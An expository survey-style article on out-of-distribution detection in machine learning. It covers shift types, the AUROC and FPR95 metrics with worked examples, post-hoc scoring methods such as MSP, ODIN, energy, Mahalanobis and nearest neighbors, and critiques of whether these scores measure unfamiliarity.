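# Out-of-distribution detection, invariant representations and causal learning: from image classifiers to autonomous vehicles

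## What counts as out-of-distribution, and how detection is measured

In machine learning, an input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Ordinary tests measure accuracy only on ID inputs, so they don't show how accurate a model will be on scans from a new hospital's machine, a city with different lane markings, or an animal absent from the training set. OOD detection means flagging such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can take over, while OOD generalization means predicting correctly on them anyway. Most research on both concerns image classifiers, though people building vehicles and robots arguably need it most.

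In this definition, "a different distribution" covers many kinds of difference. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition and that authors often leave theirs implicit.

### Kinds of shift

Suppose a classifier is trained on sharp photographs of cats and dogs. A blurred photograph of a cat looks unlike the training data, but the right answer is still "cat", which is one of the labels the classifier can give. If the photograph shows an airplane instead, every label it can give is wrong.

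The blurred cat is an example of covariate shift, where the inputs look different but their correct labels are still known classes. If x is the input and y is the label, a data distribution splits into P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), how likely each label is for a given input. Covariate shift changes only P(x). The airplane is an example of semantic shift, where y is a class that the training set doesn't contain.

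A third kind, concept shift, changes P(y|x), so the same input now has a different right answer. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone with slowly wearing actuators. The same motor command comes to produce a different movement, and a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes dangerously inaccurate. A detector that examines only the inputs can't detect this shift if they look the same as before. Sinha and colleagues also list label shift, where the classes change in frequency but not in appearance, as when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians.

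Authors use these terms inconsistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats "concept shift" and "semantic shift" as synonyms and applies both to new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed. That definition is hard to reconcile with new classes, such as airplanes appearing among images of cats, because the new images also change P(x). *COOkeD* (2025) defines semantic shift as a change in P(y) large enough to introduce new classes, which is closest to the usage here.

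Papers also disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurred cat, and this disagreement matters more in practice. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts such images as ID, because a blurry dog is still a dog. *COOkeD* follows the same rule. But *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as OOD, and so in effect did the paper that started the field, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It took a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative and used product reviews as the OOD set, although product reviews can be positive or negative too. Two papers can therefore both report "OOD detection" results but score the same answer on the blurred cat differently.

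Zhang and colleagues tried to define OOD formally. They call a second distribution OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. Read literally, this would also include heavily blurred pictures of cats if the training set had no blurred pictures. In practice, a further rule excludes them by counting inputs with known labels as ID.

In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) propose that detection should pick out the inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This is probably the most useful criterion. For most classifiers, it covers inputs from new classes, but for a medical classifier that should act only on images exactly like its training images, it covers any departure from them, including blur. The right target depends on what the designers want from the system and cannot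 be determined from the data.

### From pixels to a score

In a neural-network classifier, a feature extractor turns the input into a vector of numbers, called features, and a final layer turns the features into one raw number per class, called logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the cat logit is 2 and the dog logit is 0, softmax gives 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

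The probabilities have to sum to one across the known classes, and there is no entry for "neither". So a high probability for "cat" means that the evidence favours cat over dog, but the picture may show neither. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the classifier may label the airplane with great confidence if it has the features that separate cats from dogs.

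An OOD detector adds a score and a threshold to the classifier. The score is a single number for each input, such as the highest softmax probability or a distance between feature vectors. The detector passes inputs on the familiar side of the threshold to the classifier and flags the rest. A post-hoc detector computes its score from a trained model without retraining it.

Unfamiliar inputs and misclassified inputs are different things, though people often confuse them. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can fail on a rare input even when the test distribution exactly matches the training distribution, because a finite training set had too few examples like it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore treat misclassification detection, which looks for errors on in-distribution inputs, as a separate task. Conversely, Boult et al., in *Learning and the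 Unknown*, warn that a model need not be uncertain about inputs from an unknown class.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten inputs

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, test detectors on a mixture of inputs from the training distribution and inputs from another distribution. The detector has to decide which distribution each input came from. In deployment, nobody knows the proportions. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because a detector that never flags anything scores 99% if 99% of inputs are in-distribution.

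The two standard measures get round this by treating the ID and OOD inputs separately. Suppose some detector gives the cat-and-dog classifier's inputs these invented scores, where higher means more familiar and the blurred cat counts as ID:

| Score | Input | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | cat | ID |
| 0.97 | dog | ID |
| 0.96 | airplane | OOD |
| 0.95 | cat | ID |
| 0.90 | dog | ID |
| 0.80 | dog | ID |
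| 0.70 | fox | OOD |
| 0.60 | blurred cat | ID |
| 0.50 | truck | OOD |
| 0.30 | handwritten digit | OOD |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input is scored as more familiar than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Six ID and four OOD inputs make 24 pairs. Two of the ID inputs outscore the airplane, five outscore the fox, and all six outscore the truck and the digit. The ID input therefore scores as more familiar in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

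FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only six ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to accept the blurred cat. At that threshold, the detector also accepts the airplane and the fox, which are two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%.

The measures can change by very different amounts. Raising the blurred cat's score from 0.60 to 0.75 increases AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.83, but it halves FPR95 to 25% because the threshold now excludes the fox. FPR95 depends heavily on the least familiar-looking ID inputs. In a real test, Liang and colleagues ran the 2016 softmax baseline with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as ID data and cropped pictures from another dataset as OOD data. The baseline had a high AUROC of 0.953, but its FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning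 that it accepted about a third of the OOD pictures as ID.

Papers also differ in which class they count as "positive", which matters when comparing their results. Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their metric of nearly the same name is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the table, catching all four OOD inputs requires flagging every input that scores 0.96 (the airplane's score) or lower. This also flags four of the six cats and dogs, so the error rate is 67% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

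Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. That makes them easy to compare across test sets, but it also means they don't show an operator what share of alarms will be real. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 5% of ID inputs and catch half of the OOD ones. On 100,000 inputs, half of them OOD, it would raise 25,000 correct alarms and 2,500 false ones. If only 100 were OOD, its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same, but it would raise 50 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred would be real. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does vary with the proportions. But it reflects the proportions in the test set, which may be very different from those on a road.

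### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers call OOD inputs near-OOD if they closely resemble the known classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a fox is near-OOD and harder to detect than a handwritten digit, which is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark suite, treats datasets as near-OOD if they differ from the ID data only in their classes, and as far-OOD if they also have an obviously different style.

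When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, *OpenOOD v1.5* uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the near-OOD sets, which also show objects, but from other classes. The far-OOD sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures because they overlapped with the CIFAR data.

For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes range very widely, the OOD sets were sorted by how well existing detectors did on them instead of by how closely they resembled the ImageNet classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still sorts them this way. Grouping OOD sets by difficulty is fine, but "near" on ImageNet then just means hard for detectors, so explaining a detector's poor result by saying that the inputs were near would be circular.

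### Environments and spurious features

Researchers who study generalization call ordinary training empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the data and chooses the model with the lowest average error, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L measures how bad the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the true label is yᵢ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the common example of a network trained this way on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network can get a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

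The green background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its link to the label can change. Ideally, the network would use a feature such as the animal's shape instead. Both features reduce the average error, so that error can't distinguish them. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the data in separate environments, each collected under one set of conditions, such as one country or one camera. If cows stand in pasture 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the link between cow and green varies, which is a reason to distrust it. The standard practice of shuffling all the data together discards this evidence. They propose using an invariant predictor, which is optimal in every environment at once.

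The example also shows that the kind of shift depends on what one conditions on. Moving from pasture to beach is covariate shift if one conditions on the whole photograph, because a cow on a beach is still labelled "cow". But a model that relies on the background colour is subject to concept shift, because the probability of "cow" given that colour has changed.

Arjovsky and colleagues present the cows as a thought experiment, but Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, had already tested real photographs on a commercial recognition service. The service labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". Their main experiment used motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 fixed locations in the American Southwest, so each location was in effect an environment.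 The classifier's error was 19.06% at locations it had trained on and 41.04% at new ones, for the same species in the same region. Cropping the pictures tightly around the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error still more than doubled at new locations. Background clutter is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

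Those figures and the network that produced them date from 2018, but the data is still in use. *WildIng* (2026) uses it to test models built on African savanna pictures. The test includes new species as well as new scenery, so it combines semantic and covariate shift.

### The autonomy stack

In a vehicle or robot, a classifier like these is one of several components. Sinha and colleagues describe a typical autonomy stack as having a perception system that works out where the machine is and what surrounds it, a prediction module that forecasts what other agents will do, a planner that chooses actions, and controllers that carry them out. A runtime monitor checks such a system as it operates and raises an alarm when its output should not be trusted.

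### Where the field came from

The search for odd data points is much older than machine learning. Francis Edgeworth published "On Discordant Observations" in 1887, and *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) cites it among early papers on when a statistician may reject a measurement. Statisticians mostly speak of outliers, while machine-learning researchers adopted the word "anomaly", according to *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022). In the early 2010s, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, criticized nearly all tests of recognition systems for being "closed set", with every test class known at training time, and formally defined the open-set alternative.

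Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper brought the problem to deep networks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining "out-of-distribution detection", while Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017, the year usually given for the paper's published version. Hundreds of papers followed. Much of the 2016 paper's influence came from a practical test that anyone can run, using one ordinary dataset as ID and another as OOD.

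By then several communities were working on overlapping problems under different names. Yang and colleagues sorted them out as follows.

| Task | What it flags | Must it also classify known inputs? | Where the odd inputs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate shift | No | In new data |
| Semantic anomaly detection, or novelty detection | New classes | No | In new data |
| Open-set recognition | New classes | Yes | In new data |
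| OOD detection (mainstream use) | New classes | Yes, with exceptions | In new data |
| Outlier detection | Any departure from the majority | No | Already in the dataset |

On this account, open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly identical. They differ mainly in that open-set researchers usually hold back some classes of a single dataset, while OOD researchers usually bring in a different dataset. Wang and colleagues instead assign semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to OOD detection. But in their experiments, methods that did well on one task's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's, which tends to support treating them as nearly the same task. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, find that models trained on both images and text have blurred the boundaries further,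 leaving OOD detection and anomaly detection as the active problems.

Research on generalization developed largely separately from this work. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a theory of learning from different domains in 2010, and in 2011 Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott studied how to generalize from several related classification tasks to a new one without labels. Domain adaptation lets the learner use some data from the new conditions, usually unlabelled, whereas domain generalization does not. The causal branch came a little later. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski trace it from invariant causal prediction in 2016 to the 2019 attempt by Arjovsky and colleagues to do the same with deep networks. Invariant causal prediction assumes that parts of the data distribution vary while the underlying causal mechanisms stay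 constant.

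## Scoring inputs with an already trained classifier

A post-hoc detector can compute its score from a trained classifier's logits, from the features that the final layer turns into logits, or from both. Each choice depends on an assumption about how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs, and detectors tend to fail when that assumption is wrong.

### Scores from the logits

The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's probability for its top class:

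MSP(x) = max_c e^(f_c(x)) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x))

Here f_c(x) is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. MSP assumes that the classifier is less sure of its top class on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, though the probability it gives that class can still be high. The digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested was very confident about random noise, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. MSP did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, it separated newspaper text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 0.61.

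Liang and colleagues tried to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs with a method called ODIN. It divides every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax, and it nudges the pixels of the image in the direction that raises the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

S(x; T) is the classifier's top probability for x at temperature T, and ε sets the size of the nudge. The score is the classifier's top probability for the nudged image x̃. The method relies on the empirical observation that the nudge tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images.

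The temperature helps because the ordinary softmax saturates. Logits of (10, 5, 0) and (20, 10, 0) give nearly equal top probabilities, 0.993 and 0.99995, although the top logit's lead is twice as large in the second case. At a high temperature T, such as 1,000, the top probability is roughly (1/N)(1 + (f_max − f̄)/T), where N is the number of classes, f_max is the top logit and f̄ is the average logit. The score then ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average, which is 5 in the first case and 10 in the second.

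In 2017, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for one network trained on CIFAR-10, but only from 38.9% to 23.4% for another network on the same test. Liang and colleagues set T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images. They found that the choice of tuning images mattered little. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that people deploying a detector often have no such images.

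ODIN still uses the softmax, which ignores the overall level of the logits. Two other scores keep it. The maximum logit is simply f_max. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x))

Low energy means familiar, so detectors use −E(x) as the score. For logits of (10, 5, 0), the sum is about 22,026 + 148 + 1 = 22,175, whose logarithm is 10.0, so the energy is −10.0. Three invented inputs show how the scores differ:

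| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 10 | −10.0 |
| (5, 0, −5) | 0.993 | 5 | −5.0 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.500 | 10 | −10.7 |

MSP doesn't distinguish the first two inputs, but the second is much less familiar according to the other scores. The third, which might be a photograph of both a cat and a dog, is the least familiar of the three according to MSP and the most familiar according to energy. Liu and colleagues show that log MSP = E(x) + f_max, so MSP is in effect the energy score with the level of the top logit, f_max, removed.

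The first two rows resemble a real case. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. On average over six OOD datasets, switching from MSP to energy reduced FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On pictures of textures, AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

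Energy and the maximum logit both rely on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker evidence for every class. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. Training raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum, and this lowers the energy of ID inputs. They also interpret energy as a stand-in for how probable the input is. The argument isn't conclusive, because the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit would change the energy by 5 and leave the loss unchanged. Trained networks therefore often assign low energy to familiar inputs in practice, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

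*CORE* (2026) also describes a limitation that all the logit scores share. The final layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights, and any part of the feature vector that this matrix maps to zero has no effect on the logits. An unfamiliar input can be unusual only in that part and still get confident logits.

### Distances between features

Feature scores use the whole vector. Lee and colleagues summarize the training data by the average feature vector μ_c of each class and by one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, which records how features vary around their class averages. If φ(x) is the feature vector of an input, its squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

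d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the score is −min_c d_c(x), so an input counts as familiar if it is near at least one class. The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against the usual spread. If features typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a deviation of 5 adds only 0.25 to the distance in the first direction but 25 in the second.

The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs land far from every class average. It also assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues point out that features distributed this way would give class probabilities with exactly the form of a softmax, but a softmax classifier's features can be distributed quite differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports a statistical test on the features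 of a trained network that rejected the Gaussian assumption.

In the 2018 experiments with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, ODIN had an FPR95 of 13.5%, compared with 45.5% for the Mahalanobis distance on the final features and 67.5% for MSP. Lee and colleagues then tried two additions to the distance, either of which was enough to beat ODIN. Nudging the input as ODIN does reduced the distance's FPR95 to 7.7%, combining distances from many layers of the network reduced it to 8.6%, and doing both reduced it to 3.6%.

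Researchers have since mostly gone back to using the last features alone. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) re-examined the layers using confidence scores instead of distances, and found that the final layer was usually the best one to use alone. Averaging over several layers helped CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, but made little difference to ordinary supervised vision transformers.

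The Mahalanobis distance works well on some modern networks and badly on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of this difference to the length of the feature vectors. In a comparison of two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with NINCO as the OOD dataset, SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while an older transformer had an FPR95 of 31.3%, even though SwinV2-B was more accurate on ImageNet (87.1% against 84.5%). The lengths of SwinV2-B's feature vectors varied far more than they would under the Gaussian model, and inputs with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. This also explains why the detector can accept a plain black image, which activates the network only weakly and so produces a short vector.

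Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distances. This lowered the FPR95 of SwinV2-B on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 simple tests with synthetic images such as noise, and SwinV2-B failed ten before the change and none after. Averaged over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalization made the older transformer slightly worse, which fits the explanation because its vector lengths were already close to Gaussian.

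The relative Mahalanobis distance, an earlier fix from 2021, fits one extra Gaussian to all the training features regardless of class. Its score is −(min_c d_c(x) − d₀(x)), where d₀ is the distance under that Gaussian. An unfamiliar input should fit its nearest class poorly compared with how well it fits the data as a whole, and deviations common to all kinds of images should cancel out. *SABRE* (2026) credits the method with better near-OOD detection, but on the 44 models of Müller and Hein, its average of 41.8% was barely better than that of the plain distance.

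Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption altogether. Their k-nearest-neighbor score normalizes the features, stores those of all the training images, and measures the Euclidean distance from a new input to its k-th closest training image:

score(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" scores an input by its distance to the kth nearest training image in feature space. It uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10, so a few odd training images close to the input can't make it look familiar. The method assumes only that OOD inputs lie far from the training data in feature space. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis results were very uneven, at 9.2% on house numbers but 83.5% on scenes.

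The network's training mattered more than the choice of distance. When Sun and colleagues used a network trained to pull images of the same class together in feature space, the nearest-neighbor FPR95 fell to 11.1%. Their ranking of the two distances doesn't hold in general, however. On the 44 ImageNet models, nearest neighbors averaged 48.9%, worse than either the plain or the normalized Mahalanobis distance. This may be because Euclidean distance weights every direction equally, including those in which familiar images vary a lot.

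### Reshaped activations and combined scores

Some detectors edit the features before computing a score from the logits. *ReAct* (2021) is meant for unfamiliar inputs that produce a few abnormally large activations (entries of the feature vector), which can inflate the logits. It replaces each activation h with min(h, c), where c might be the 90th percentile of activations on ID data. It then recomputes the logits and applies a score such as energy.

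Suppose the cat logit is the sum of three activations. A real cat produces (3, 3, 4) and an unfamiliar object produces (0, 1, 9), so both get a logit of 10. Capping each activation at 4 leaves the cat's logit at 10 but lowers the object's to 5.

According to *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ASH prunes some activations and rescales the rest, while SCALE only rescales. Both methods rely on the edit raising the scores of familiar inputs relative to those of unfamiliar ones, but this effect can reverse from one architecture to another. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on ImageNet classifiers. The average AUROCs of ASH and SCALE were 0.86 and 0.88 on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, but 0.17 and 0.29 on Swin-B, a transformer. AUROCs this far below 0.5 mean that the detectors usually rated OOD images as more familiar than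 ID ones.

Even results for a single architecture can conflict. Müller and Hein report an FPR95 of 99.5% for ASH on a ConvNeXt-B, while Hassan and colleagues report 54.5%. The two evaluations share three of their five OOD datasets. For Müller and Hein's average to reach 99.5%, their rates on those three must have been close to 100%, much higher than the rates Hassan and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from the networks' weights or the detector's settings, which suggests that ASH is fragile.

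Hassan and colleagues think that many networks discard useful information before any of these detectors can use it. These networks produce a map of activations across the image for each feature and then average each map, so a strong response in one corner looks the same as a weak response everywhere. When they added the standard deviation of each map to its average, FPR95 fell from 69.1% to 37.2% with nearest-neighbor scoring on Swin-B.

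Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the two sources of evidence more directly. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and splits the features of a new input into a part along those directions and a residual r(x) outside them. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the method as augmenting the logits with the length of this residual. The length, multiplied by a constant α, acts as the logit of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The resulting ranking is the same as that of

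score(x) = −E(x) − α‖r(x)‖

ViM therefore assumes that an unfamiliar input has either weak logits or a large residual. It can detect the inputs that *CORE* describes, which are unusual in ways that the final layer ignores. On the 44 ImageNet models, it averaged 41.9%, the best result in that comparison among methods not based on the Mahalanobis distance.

Combining scores helps only if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a normalized MSP score to a normalized Mahalanobis score. The sum did better than either score alone for some models when the OOD images were textures. It had no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD, a dataset whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet's. ViM didn't consistently beat the simpler scores either.

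### Do the scores measure unfamiliarity?

Li and colleagues think that changing the formula would not fix the problem, because neither logit scores nor feature scores measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A logit score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to give, and a feature score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training images. They ran a series of experiments on cases where this uncertainty or distance does not show which distribution the input came from.

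One of these trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. On pictures of dogs, the network's features overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had only required features that separate animals from two kinds of vehicle, not features that separate dogs from cats.

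Logit scores fail on such inputs too, since the logits are computed from the same features. In another experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs "truck" as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Logit scores also did about as well as chance at detecting pictures of striped patterns when the classifier was a large network (a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer) trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

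The opposite error occurs when a familiar input is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, although the dataset gives each photograph only one label. Li and colleagues tried to separate photographs that human annotators had given several labels from ImageNet-OOD, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. In the earlier table, the energy score worked well on an input that strongly suggested two classes. Real multi-label photographs are evidently harder, because the researchers found raised uncertainty on them across a variety of scores.

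Flagging a photograph of two objects is a false alarm if the aim is to find new classes. It may still be useful if a person reviews every flagged image, since the classifier could easily have chosen the wrong object.

To see how much of the problem lies in the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID and OOD features from examples of both, which no real detector could do. Even the oracle made errors on held-out images. The largest model they tested was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data. Its oracle still had an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD.

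Their claim that this error is irreducible is too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate features with a flat boundary. A curved boundary, such as the Mahalanobis distance produces, might separate some of the remaining images. The result suggests that the features overlap a good deal, but it doesn't establish a limit on every possible detector. An AUROC just under 0.95 would also be a good result for any detector that works without OOD examples.

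The real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, and a second experiment helps to explain why. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD dataset. This improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, apparently because most directions in feature space add noise to the distance. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals, so nobody can choose the right ones without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will turn up. This is perhaps their most serious finding for anyone hoping to improve a distance formula, because the features contain useful information that the detector has no way to isolate.

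The objection also fits a finding in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which reports that post-hoc scores get worse when all the training images come from a single domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection. Training on only one kind of image does little to make a classifier learn features that would set other kinds apart.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Li and colleagues took a language model trained on many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions. Every logit score classified at least 95% of these pairs as in-distribution. But the pairs have the same three labels as the training data (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so this is covariate shift under the usual definition, and a detector of new classes should accept them.

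### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

A common objection to maximum softmax probability (MSP) is that it uses the wrong kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model has seen, as when a blurred picture might be a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to know which model is right, and it should be larger for unfamiliar inputs.

Deep ensembles estimate it by training several networks independently and comparing their predictions. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over the weights of one network. In both cases, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

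H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + epistemic uncertainty

H is entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and log 2, or about 0.69, for an even split between two classes. If every network in an ensemble gives 50% to cat and 50% to dog, the average prediction and each network's prediction both have an entropy of 0.69, so the epistemic part is 0. If half the networks are certain of "cat" and the other half are certain of "dog", the average prediction is the same, but each network's prediction has an entropy of 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. MSP on the average prediction is 0.5 in both cases.

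Li and colleagues reply that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about labels. It shrinks as the ID data grows and disappears in the limit, yet airplanes would still be OOD for a cat-and-dog classifier trained on infinite data. So a detector based on epistemic uncertainty should get worse as the classifier gets more data. They demonstrated this by fitting a Bayesian linear layer on top of fixed ResNet-18 features, with airplane, dog and truck as the classes. As they added training data, the uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, until detection performance was close to that of an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

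The argument is convincing for a linear layer, where enough data determines every weight, but it is less clear for whole networks. Unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would determine what a network should answer for cats and dogs, but two networks that agree on all of those pictures might still disagree about an airplane, depending on their architecture and on how training happens to extend their answers beyond the data. An ensemble might therefore keep some of its value as the data grows, though nothing in its training ensures that its members will disagree on out-of-distribution inputs.

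### The case for post-hoc scores

Defenders of post-hoc detection mostly cite its practical advantages. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) note that these detectors are simple to add to an existing model and require neither retraining nor OOD examples in advance. Müller and Hein add that the best classifiers often come from pretraining on large datasets, some of them private, so most users couldn't repeat the training. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Li and colleagues themselves found that training on example outliers can make a classifier less accurate under covariate shift, and they have separate objections to generative models of the input.

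Most of these methods need little computation. MSP and energy use only the logits, which the classifier produces anyway. The Mahalanobis distance takes one pass over the training data to estimate the averages and the covariance. Nearest neighbors requires storing a vector for every training image, but Sun and colleagues point out that modern software can search billions of vectors in milliseconds. ODIN is slower because it computes a gradient and then runs the network again on the nudged image.

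A post-hoc detector also leaves the classifier's predictions, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. But at the threshold used for FPR95, the system wrongly flags one familiar input in twenty as out-of-distribution, and the experiments on multi-label photographs suggest that ambiguous inputs will be overrepresented among these errors.

*Mining the Shadows* (2026) replies with a theoretical argument that the logits contain information the usual scores don't use. When a classifier sees a real cat, the runner-up logits tend to rank the other classes by their similarity to cats, so "dog" comes above "truck". Under the assumptions of the paper's model, an unfamiliar input labelled "cat" shares some local details with cats but lacks their overall structure, and the order of its runner-up logits is on average reversed. A detector could look for that reversal without retraining the classifier. The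 paper adds that noise in the logits can hide this reversal. The argument also helps little with the dogs that a network can't tell from cats, because inputs with the same features have the same logits.

The defenders' best evidence is that detection improves with broad pretraining. Müller and Hein report that a ConvNeXtV2-B trained only on ImageNet had an average FPR95 of 58.8% with MSP and 37.5% with Mahalanobis++. The same network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, had 36.5% and 21.0%. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. They argue that a model trained to separate more classes learns more features that might reveal a new one.

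Some of this improvement may come from pretraining on the test classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of pictures from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that larger collection has already learned the classes that are meant to be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that such networks were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, while their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. This may be acceptable in practice, since a model trained on more kinds of objects should be better at detecting those outside its current task. But the benchmark is then a poor guide to how the same model would handle an object that was also missing from its pretraining.

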